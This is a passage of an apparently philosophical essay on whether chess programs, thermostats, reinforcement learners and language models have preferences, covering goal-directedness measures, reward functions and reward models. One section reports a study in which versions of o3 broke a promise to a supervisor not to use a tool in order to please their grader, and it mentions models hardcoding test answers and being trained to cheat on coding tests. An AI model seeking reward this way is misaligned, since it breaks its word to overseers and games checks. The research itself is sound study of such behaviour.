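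The observer can break the tie by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what the agent is likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Engineers who infer rewards from behaviour usually assume that people are rational except for random slips, which rules out the second and third rows of the table. But this assumption leads them to mistake systematic errors for wants. If a beginner loses every game of chess by the same blunder, they will tend to infer that she likes losing. Anyone watching would reject that conclusion, but only because they assume that people play to win. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from the wide agreement in such judgements that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

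Looking inside an agent can also help identify its preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker with a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he is betting very confidently. Alice may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and thinks from his manner that he will win. If Alice is a program, reading its code could show which explanation is right. In the first case, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Brains have no such labelled parts, and even in a program this method works only if the part labelled as an estimate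 of winning really is one.

### A chess program that scores positions

A simple chess program keeps a record of the board, applies the rules to find the legal moves, and scores positions with a formula. Suppose the formula gives 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total from the program's. The program tries each of its moves, then each possible reply, and scores the resulting positions. It rates each move by the lowest score any reply can produce, on the assumption that the opponent will make that reply, and selects the move with the highest rating.

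Suppose the two sides have equal material, and the program's queen can either take a pawn or retreat. Taking the pawn would leave the program at +1 after most replies, but one reply captures the queen and leaves it at −8. After the retreat, no reply wins anything, so the worst result is 0, and the program chooses to retreat. Stronger programs look many moves further ahead and also score things like king safety, but they can work the same way.

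An engineer can revalue a piece in this program much as Adams and Dickinson devalued their rats' food. The program will give up a bishop for a rook, which gains it 2 points. If she changes the value of a bishop from 3 to 6, it will stop making such exchanges in many positions, without further practice. So the bishop's value is a genuine variable by the stricter functionalist standard, which requires that some intervention be able to change it. The scores also combine with something like beliefs. If she changes the rules in the program's memory so that bishops move only one square, it will look for different moves even though the scores stay the same.

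Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, calls this arrangement goal-directed control, a term from psychology. The system represents how good outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and it uses both to calculate how good each action is. Dung also recognizes a minimal kind of goal, based on Dennett's intentional stance. A chess program has goals in this sense too, because an opponent can often predict its moves by supposing that it is trying to capture her queen. A pocket calculator does not, because supposing that it wants to get its sums right doesn't improve anyone's predictions of its answers.

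Hausman's account is harder to apply. The program's scores compare positions, and they are total within chess, since nothing else influences which move it selects. They are even subjective in one respect, because the program scores the board as its memory records it. If the memory wrongly contained a knight where there was a pawn, the program would act on the error, as Nora did with the coffee. The program also satisfies choice determination better than people do, because it never selects a move it has scored below another, whereas Paul started an episode he had judged worse than going to bed.

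If any ranking that influences choice counts as an evaluation, the chess program has preferences among positions. But the case is weak if an evaluation has to include what the agent finds relevant. A bishop is worth 3 in the program because a programmer entered that number, and nothing in the program corresponds to valuing bishops for a reason. Hausman would grant the program preferences only in Guala's sense, as dispositions.

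The scores might also be forecasts. Some programs score a position by the estimated chance of winning from it, and a commentator could use the same number just to describe the game. The score is an evaluative representation if it encodes how favourable the position is to the system, as opposed to what the position is like. We can't tell which it encodes from the number alone, because its role depends on how the program uses it. A program altered to choose the move with the lowest score would make the same forecasts but play to lose.

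If she also reversed the sign of every score, the program would play exactly as before. These two versions are Armstrong and Mindermann's rational and anti-rational planners, but a functionalist needn't decide which is the real one. In both, whatever state leads the program to select a move plays the role of ranking that move higher, and the minus sign only changes how the scores are written. The difference could matter more for people, because wanting something is also connected with pleasure and regret, which a chess program lacks.

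Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes a condition for counting an internal state as a representation that directs behaviour. The state must make a specific contribution to bringing about some outcome under varying conditions, and that contribution must not be tied to any particular behaviour. The chess scores seem to meet this condition, since they help the program win material against very different replies and lead to different moves each time. Ward thinks researchers should attribute such content much more sparingly than they do.

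### A lookup table and a thermostat

Suppose someone copies the program's move from every possible position into a table and deletes the program. A new machine plays by finding each position in the table and making the move listed beside it. Nobody could build such a table for the whole of chess, but a machine that used one would play exactly the same games as the program.

A strong revealed preference theorist has to give the two machines the same preferences. Dennett seems to have to do the same, because an opponent can predict the table's moves just as well by supposing that it wants her queen. A functionalist who accepts only adjustable variables can tell the machines apart, because the table contains no value for a bishop that an engineer could raise. To make it protect its bishops, she would have to find and rewrite every entry in which it gives one up. If the rules changed so that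 a player with no legal moves won instead of drawing, the table would keep making the same moves, like Adams's highly trained rats, which kept pressing the lever for pellets they had come to dislike.

Real systems can come close to this. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game go, included a network that could choose a move without searching ahead. Even on its own, this network played at a high level. Unlike a table, it could respond to positions it had never encountered. Dung would class a system that has learned only which actions to take as habitual. He says that habitual control still manifests preferences between states of the world, but that only goal-directed control responds directly to how good those states are.

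A thermostat, which is a simpler case, turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above that, and its owner can change the setting. Because the setting is an adjustable state that affects what the thermostat does, even a strict functionalist could treat it as a candidate for a preference. But it doesn't combine with anything like a belief about what the heater does. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch it on in a cold room and leave it on as the room got colder. The engineer who wanted the room at 20 degrees would see the problem. Her ranking of temperatures explains why she built the thermostat as she did, but the thermostat contains only a rule that suited her purpose in the conditions she expected.

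### Measuring from behaviour

Several research groups have tried to turn these intuitions into tests. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description specifies what the system does in response to each input, while an agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action for reaching it. An observer with equal initial confidence in the two kinds of description can use Bayes' rule to calculate from the system's behaviour how likely it is to be an agent.

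They tested this method on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The method compared two descriptions of the object, as a device that could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, or as an agent that had one of the balloons as its goal. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, the method still classed it as an agent, because no simple set of reactions would have got it there. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the method classed it as a device.

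Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. They treat AlphaGo's network as a strong candidate for agency even without search, because it is easy to say that it wants to win at go, whereas a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of numbers. By the same reasoning, the lookup table is an agent.

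The result also depends on the observer. One who ignores how long a calculation takes can redescribe any agent as a device containing a program that works out the best action, which adds a fixed length to the description. The chess program is such a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities are subjective, and suggest that an observer could count computing time against a description.

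MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. They describe a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and then moves one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction of this kind gives each move the probability it actually has. The measure is then the average logarithm of those probabilities minus the logarithm for a random guess:

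(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any utility function whose value its actions cannot affect.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable, since such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they note that a minus sign could distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it. The measure also has the same problem as the twitching robot example. Any policy that is uniquely best for the chosen function gets the maximum score, and a function that rewards twitching makes twitching uniquely best. So a high score is informative only if the researcher had an independent reason to suspect that function, as with cheese and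 mice.

### Measuring by intervention

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that, under a purely behavioural test, something that succeeds by luck can seem to have a purpose. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

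Their example is also a mouse, this time on ice. It aims left or right, and ends up on the side it aimed for 75 per cent of the time and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it aims left, with probability 0.3. Suppose the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this over many trials. If the mouse is an agent, it will start to aim left. It should also aim left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75 per cent of the time.

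Applied to the machines above, the behavioural test, the causal test and the strict version of functionalism disagree.

| Machine | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Functionalism, adjustable variables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching robot | Device | Not an agent | No preferences |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Not an agent | One adjustable setting |
| Lookup table | Agent | Not an agent | No preferences |
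| Chess program | Agent | Agent, if it receives the new rules | Preferences among positions |

Kenton and colleagues add that the answer can change if the observer includes the process that created the system. If the engineers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Similarly, whoever compiled the lookup table would have filled it in differently under different rules. This explains where the purpose in a simple machine comes from. It also means that, under this test, what people would ordinarily call the engineer's preference can belong to the designers and the machine together.

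The test also requires the observer to distinguish informing a system from rebuilding it. Typing new rules into the chess program's memory seems like informing it, because the program has a part that stores how the world works, which an engineer can change without touching the scores. The table has no such part, so rewriting its entries seems like building another table. The causal test therefore doesn't mention beliefs but seems to need something like them, as economists did when they tried to infer Tony's preference from where he ate.

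Newer work has moved towards combining evidence from a system's behaviour with evidence from its internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that as systems grow more capable, success alone becomes a weaker sign of their aims, because a system may behave well as a means to quite different ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intention. Part of the test is whether a system keeps to a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it. Systems with no goal representation, whose behaviour is purely reactive, get the lowest grade. The lookup table plays as steadily as the chess program, but someone who inspected its internals would give it that grade.

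*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Behavioural measures depend on which goals the observer thinks of testing, and examining a system's internal states raises the further problem of which ones to count as goals. This is a fair criticism of measures like MacDermott and colleagues', but the chess program is a counterexample to the general conclusion, because whether raising the bishop's value would change its moves does not depend on the observer. The criticism is more persuasive for large networks, where no engineer has labelled a score.

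### Unity of purpose

Nicholas Shea (2026), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, distinguishes being outcome-directed from being goal-directed. A system is outcome-directed if its behaviour reliably brings about certain results, which an observer can establish from the outside. It is goal-directed if it has real internal representations of goals and uses them to select what to do. The lookup table is only outcome-directed, while the chess program is both.

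Shea's main point concerns coherence, meaning that a system does not keep undoing its own work. Outcome-directed behaviour has some coherence by definition, because an observer can't attribute a steady result to a system that works against itself. Internal goals don't guarantee coherence. For example, a chess program might count only pieces on its odd-numbered moves and consider only its king's safety on its even-numbered moves. It might send a defender away from the king to win a pawn, bring the defender back on the next move, and lose the pawn again. Both goals are in the program, and each controls the moves on its turn, but the program has no ranking that combines them.

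Shea therefore argues that an account of agency based on internal representations should also require a way to weigh goals against one another fairly consistently. A guest at a buffet who wants both food and her friends' good opinion needs to give each a fairly stable weight, or she will overeat at one moment and undo the effect of her restraint at another. An ordinary chess program can add everything into one number because its programmer chose the weights, so a pawn is always worth the same amount of safety. Shea expects systems to need such mechanisms more as the ways they choose and control their actions become more complex. A machine could represent many goals accurately and still have only partial evaluations.

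## Whether a reward function gives a trained system preferences

A chess programmer can type in the value of a bishop, but in reinforcement learning the programmer writes a rule for scoring results, and the system learns by trial and error what to do. The rule may express the programmer's ranking and have no counterpart inside the system. If so, it would be wrong to say that the system wants reward or that the rule is its utility function, as people often do.

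### Reward, return and value

At each step, the learner receives a state, meaning information about its current situation, and selects an action. The situation changes, and the reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what has just happened. The return is the total reward over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the return is

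G = r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₃ + …

The learner's policy determines which action it selects in each state. A value estimate is the learner's estimate of the return it will get from a state, or from taking a certain action there, if it then follows its policy.

An action can have a high value even if it earns no reward itself. Haas points out in *Reinforcement learning* that grinding coffee beans is hardly worthwhile in itself but has value as a step towards drinking the coffee. Suppose that drinking coffee earns 1, grinding earns 0, and drinking a glass of water earns 0.5 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, grinding has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is higher than the water's 0.5.

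The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes Q-learning, a method by which a learner can work out such values from experience. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After each step, it moves that number towards

R + γQ(s′, a′)

where R is the reward, γ is the factor for delay (here 0.9), and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the new state. Suppose the learner already values drinking at 1 and grinding at 0. The next time it grinds, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the value of grinding rises. In this way, credit for the coffee passes back to the steps that led to it.

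### Whose ranking it is

A reward function ranks courses of behaviour by their returns. If pressing lever A earns 1, pressing lever B earns 0.6 and delay doesn't matter, then pressing A twice and B once (2.6) ranks above pressing A once and B twice (2.2).

This ranking usually comes from the designer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the user defines the reward function to encourage the behaviour she wants. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent. They distinguish the task from how Alice conveys it to Bob, and treat reward as a way of conveying it. On this view, the reward function can express Alice's ranking whether or not Bob comes to have one.

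A reward function can also fail to match its designer's ranking. Designers often add small rewards for intermediate steps to help the learner make progress. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. For example, a designer who wants a clean floor might reward a robot for picking up a brush. The robot could then get a higher return from a day of picking up the brush and dropping it than from a day of sweeping, though the designer would rank the day of sweeping higher.

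### Which rankings fit a reward function

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing expected total reward. This is the reward hypothesis, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it holds. They represent a goal as a preference relation over histories and over gambles among histories, and give five axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, and the others are:

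- Independence: as with Nora's coin tosses, a preference between two prizes carries over to gambles that are otherwise the same.
- Continuity: if someone ranks an apple above a banana and the banana above chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as the banana.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

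All but temporal γ-indifference come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function over histories. The reward for a step could then be the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but that amount may depend on everything that came before. Engineers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms exactly when it has a utility function of the form

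u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the step t followed by the history h, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is its factor.

Some sensible goals violate these axioms. For example, a designer might want a taxi to be as fast as possible, provided that it stays within its energy budget on average.

| | Speed score | Energy left in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | −1 |
| Slow route | 4 | 0 |
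| Staying parked | 0 | 1 |

She prefers the slow route because the fast one exceeds the budget. But suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives at all. The taxi then averages a speed of 5 with the fast route, which just stays within the budget, and only 2 with the slow route. She now prefers the fast route, so her preferences violate independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with a limit on an average cannot always be expressed as a single reward.

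*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function can encode only goals that satisfy completeness, meaning that all their parts can be compared with one another. Someone who cannot rank the loss of the pyramids against the loss of the giant panda would still have to give each a number, and so would end up ranking them. Much of this difficulty comes from using a single number for reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a designer who may use several numbers can specify any set of deterministic policies.

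### Opposite turns in two rooms

Abel and colleagues describe some very simple rankings of policies and show that no Markov reward can express them. In a version of one of their examples, a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it turns a dial left or right. The designer wants it to turn the dials in opposite directions, but doesn't care which dial goes left. Suppose that over a whole run, turning left in room 1 contributes 3 to the return and turning right contributes 1, while in room 2 left contributes 2 and right contributes 4.

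| Turn in room 1 | Turn in room 2 | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 3 + 4 = 7 | Yes |
| Right | Left | 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes |
| Left | Left | 3 + 2 = 5 | No |
| Right | Right | 1 + 4 = 5 | No |

The returns of the acceptable policies add up to 10, and so do those of the unacceptable ones. The totals are equal whatever numbers the designer chooses, because each contains all four contributions once. So she can't give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

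She can solve the problem by including the robot's last turn in the state and rewarding the robot for turning the other way. Economists made the polite guest's choices consistent in much the same way, with the same drawback. If the state includes the robot's entire history, then for every deterministic policy there is a reward function that favours it.

### Two levers and three learners

These results concern the ranking a designer can express, and they would hold even if nobody trained a learner on it. To see what training can leave inside a learner, suppose lever A gives food (reward 1) and lever B gives water (reward 0.6). Three machines learn from pressing the levers.

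The habit learner stores only a tendency to press A. Each press makes the same press more likely, in proportion to the reward that follows, and the learner ends up pressing A 98 per cent of the time. The score learner stores a value for each lever and moves that value a tenth of the way towards each reward the lever gives. It ends up with 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so it presses A. The outcome learner stores what each lever gives and, separately, what each outcome is worth. From these it calculates that A is worth 1, because it gives food, and B is worth 0.6, because it gives water, so it presses A too.

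An engineer then removes the levers and gives each machine food with a reward of 0, much as experimenters made pellets unpleasant for rats. The outcome learner's stored worth for food falls to 0. The other two machines store nothing about food, so they don't change. When the engineer puts the levers back, only the outcome learner switches to B at once.

| Learner | What it stores | Lever it presses when the levers return | What it has |
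|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | A 98 per cent tendency to press A | A, almost always | A choice rule |
| Score | A is worth 1, B is worth 0.6 | A | A ranking of acts |
| Outcome | A gives food and B gives water; food was worth 1 and is now worth 0, water is worth 0.6 | B | A ranking of outcomes |

If lever A keeps giving worthless food, the score learner soon changes too. Its value for A falls to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and then 0.59, so it switches to B after five presses. The habit learner takes much longer because it doesn't update after an unrewarded press. It moves towards B only after it happens to press B, about once in 50 presses.

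The habit learner doesn't rank the levers just by pressing one more often than the other. Its 98 per cent tendency to press lever A is not an estimate of how good A is, so it can't be mistaken in the way the score learner's value of 1 can. If A had really earned 0.9 on average, that value would be wrong, and further presses would correct it.

A functionalist who accepts only adjustable variables can credit both the score learner and the outcome learner with a ranking. Raising the score learner's number for B above its number for A, or the outcome learner's number for water above its number for food, would change which lever the machine presses. But only the outcome learner's ranking combines with something like a belief. Before the food lost its value, an engineer could have made the outcome learner press B by changing its record to show that B gave the food. Similarly, Tony, who prefers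 Vesuvio, would go to its new address if he believed it had moved.

All three machines learned from the same reward function and nearly always pressed the same lever until the food changed. Neither the reward function nor the presses during training could have shown which of them ranked outcomes.

### Whether reward becomes the aim

None of the three stores anything about reward itself. The outcome learner acts to get food, although past rewards set the number it assigns to food. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward generally works this way: it shapes a policy without becoming the policy's goal. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which directly strengthen whatever led to reward, as the habit learner's rule does.

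Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the reward strengthens that processing. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but this gives it no reason to do so unless it already cares about reward. If it aims to put rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and make it less inclined to tidy up.

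Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing a system that pursues reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced people who mostly care about other things.

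Turner also denies that reward is a kind of utility function, because a utility function represents how good outcomes are, whereas a reward determines how training changes a network. Turner seems right about rewards that designers add to guide learning, such as the one for picking up the brush. But a designer can use a reward function to express her ranking of outcomes, as Alice does. The function can then represent how good outcomes are for her, even though all it does to the learner is change its weights.

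One reply is that some systems plan, and if a programmer writes a search that picks the plan with the highest expected reward, reward is the system's aim by construction. But many planning systems can't consult the true reward function and have to learn what to pursue. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares such a system to an agent whose desires a demon keeps editing. If she gives a scenario 10 points and it brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers her desire for it. The agent plans to get what she desires, which is usually something in the world, such as sweets. She might come to desire the reward signal too, but once "eating sweets" predicts the reward accurately, the demon has no error left to correct and no reason to make the signal desirable.

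Another reply is that a learner may come across the reward button by accident. Suppose a third lever gives a reward of 1.5 but no food or water. If the outcome learner never tries this lever, it keeps pressing A. If it tries the lever, it may store the lever's click as an outcome worth 1.5 and press nothing else. Turner accepts that this can happen and suggests keeping the button away from a system until it can foresee what pressing would do to it. So whether reward becomes an aim depends partly on what the learner tries during training.

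Turner had argued that a learner would not be thinking about reward early in training, so reward could not strengthen such thoughts. But a language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner later gave up this argument. He now thinks that models may pursue reward more readily than he expected in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't make reward their main aim. He also warns that an unintended solution isn't always evidence of such an aim. For example, a model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem gets a high reward, but it might do this out of a habit of making tests pass.

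### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Telling Tony that Vesuvio was open would have changed where he ate. Likewise, if a model tries to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its answers), then changing what it believes the grader rewards should change what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

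The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles. The researchers used documents because a model told directly what the grader rewarded might have recognized the test and given the answer the testers seemed to want.

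Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reversing the roles is essential because, if the documents had described only the grader's wishes, the model might have inferred that its developers wanted the same thing. A model that served its developers would then also have changed its behaviour. Because the grader and the leadership wanted opposite things, a model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often when the grader rewarded honesty.

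Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 kinds of coding task, versions of the model from later in training sided more with the grader against users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The model's choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so training had not simply made it more responsive to everyone's wishes.

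To check the method, they trained a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please one known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. The method mostly could, although a version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had taught it to cheat on coding tests. In one feature of coding style, this version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

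This is strong evidence that the late version of o3 did not just have habits that reward had strengthened, since a habit unrelated to the grader would not have depended on the model's beliefs about it. The result counts against a broad version of Turner's claim, but it doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake. A model might satisfy its grader to avoid modification, which Højmark and colleagues deliberately count as reward-seeking too. The model also didn't have to choose between reward without the task and the task without reward, which is how Turner would identify a system that aims at reward. The early version had also been through reinforcement learning but depended much less on its beliefs about the grader, which supports Turner's point that reward doesn't become an aim by definition.

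The evidence is also limited because all the o3 versions came from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and training on the documents may have changed more than beliefs. But Højmark and colleagues cite independent evidence from Anthropic, whose researchers reported in 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of graders. When the researchers worked against that representation during training, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The representation therefore affected the model's behavior, though a model can represent what a grader rewards without valuing it.

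### When a reinforcement learner is an agent

Computer scientists call any reinforcement learner an agent. Butlin defends this usage by amending the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because of what that state indicates. For example, when a bird learns to peck at red pellets, the learning connects pecking to a visual state that indicates red pellets.

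Butlin objects that Dretske's theory also covers AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures. Training adjusted AlexNet to make the correct label for each picture more likely next time. It came to have internal states that indicated pandas and led it to answer "panda", but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training would have ignored such effects even if there had been any.

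A reinforcement learner's actions do affect which states it encounters later, and its training takes this into account. Butlin therefore counts a system as an agent if, besides meeting Dretske's conditions, it produces outputs because they contribute to its success over a whole episode. The lever task can't show this because each press is rewarded immediately. Suppose instead that lever A is behind a door, and opening the door itself brings no reward. A machine that learns to open the door because this leads to food meets Butlin's extra condition.

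Even the habit learner could learn this if its rule strengthened every step that came before a reward. So a system can be an agent in Butlin's sense without ranking outcomes. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin calls this minimal agency and argues that learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something more, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons. An outcome learner that worked out that the door led to the lever and the lever to food would be a simple example.

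Butlin's forthcoming chapter *Desire in AI* considers arguments on both sides of a further question, whether reinforcement learners have desires, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. One argument in favour is that people and animals seem to form desires through similar kinds of learning. Haas reports that the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals closely follows the errors that methods like Q-learning use to update their values. But a similar learning rule need not produce similar states, since some rules produce only habits.

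Butlin's slides for *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* are about experiences that feel good or bad, but they also help to distinguish evaluating something from merely being pushed towards an action. Leaving consciousness aside, Butlin suggests that a state evaluates something if it picks that thing out and motivates a response that treats it as good or bad, such as pursuing or avoiding it. Someone who turns left at a junction only because of past conditioning has not made such an evaluation. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that an evaluative state should feed into further processing rather than cause an action directly.

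The score learner's values don't clearly meet these conditions. Butlin compares the action values of a larger system of the same type, DeepMind's Atari-playing DQN, to feelings of motivation, because they result from evaluating an action rather than contributing to that evaluation. AlphaGo had a separate network that scored possible future positions, and these scores affected which moves it selected. They are a better candidate for evaluation, and the network still produced them during play, when the system was no longer receiving rewards.

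Butlin also points out that in a simple network the reward arrives after the network has processed its input and produced an action, so it changes the weights for next time but can't affect that processing. This supports Turner's view of reward as something that changes the learner, though Butlin notes that some networks receive their past rewards as input and can use them to choose later actions.

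### Learning a reward from people's comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for how good an answer to a medical question is, so engineers often train a reward model on human judgements. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into the probability that a rater will pick answer x over answer y:

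P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

If x scores 2 and y scores 1, the probability that a rater picks x over y is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 per cent. A difference of 3 would make it about 95 per cent. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability, because it depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' picks as probable as possible.

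A probability of 73 per cent could mean that every rater found the choice fairly close, or that 73 raters in 100 firmly preferred x and the rest firmly preferred y. The formula does not distinguish these cases. It also requires a single ranking even where the raters as a group have none. Suppose the raters are Guala's university committee, whose two-to-one votes on three candidates formed a cycle. The scores that best fit these votes are equal, so the reward model treats the candidates as tied and the formula gives every comparison a probability of 50 per cent, though each member strictly ranked the candidates.

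The reward model can rank any two answers but never gives one to a user. Its scores also predict what raters would pick, and predicting a preference is different from having it. The colleague who records Nora's drinks could learn to predict her choices without liking coffee himself. Engineers do use the scores as rewards to train a policy, here a language model that writes answers, but after training they can delete the reward model without changing how the policy answers.

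The policy selects answers, but it may not contain the scores. Engineers usually penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. With the standard version of this penalty, perfect training would multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. If x and y were the only possible answers, started out equally likely and scored 2 and 1, a policy trained this way with β = 1 would give x about 73 per cent of the time. An observer with both the starting model and the trained policy could therefore recover the difference in scores from the change in probabilities. But the observer would be reconstructing it from choices, as Afriat's method derives a utility function from Ruth's purchases, and the policy might still be a very large habit learner.

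Some systems keep both the policy and the reward model after training. The policy writes, for example, ten answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The scores help to produce each selection, so an engineer who lowered the score for flattery would change what users see without retraining the policy. The two parts together therefore have a ranking that even a strict functionalist could accept. Like the score learner's ranking, it may be only a ranking of acts, since the system can score an answer without representing what will happen to the person who follows it.

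## What language models' choices and internal states show

When a language model answers without a reward model to score its drafts, any ranking that guides the answer must be in the language model itself. In 2026, several research groups looked for such rankings. Some recorded which tasks models chose, and others examined the models' internal states during the choice.

### Choosing a task and having to do it

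Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten companies. Each model named its choice on the first line and then had to do the task it chose, so its answer had a consequence, unlike an answer to a question about what it likes.

In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures or putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. When tedious and creative jobs required the same amount of text, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. A general tendency to write less would not explain that difference, which was larger in more capable models.

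In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers added 20 of their own. They first asked models to write whatever they liked, which mostly produced contemplative essays on subjects like memory, attention and silence. They then wrote questions that would lead to similar text. Nearly every model ranked these "leisure" questions first, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. All 20 models ranked requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements low. The gap between the top and bottom types was typically wide enough that a model would choose the top one 97 per cent of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

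The last experiment used tasks from real occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate near the bottom, though rankings varied more across models than they had for questions. The models chose without being told that the researchers would cut their answers off after about a paragraph.

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them avoid asking whether models are conscious or feel pleasure. Their results are good evidence of preferences in that sense. But they also call the models "tedium-averse" and "leisure-seeking", which suggests a motive that the choices alone don't establish. By design, the leisure questions have answers that resemble what models write when nobody gives them a topic. A model might choose these questions because it rates them highly, or because a habit of producing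 such text also makes it select questions that lead to it.

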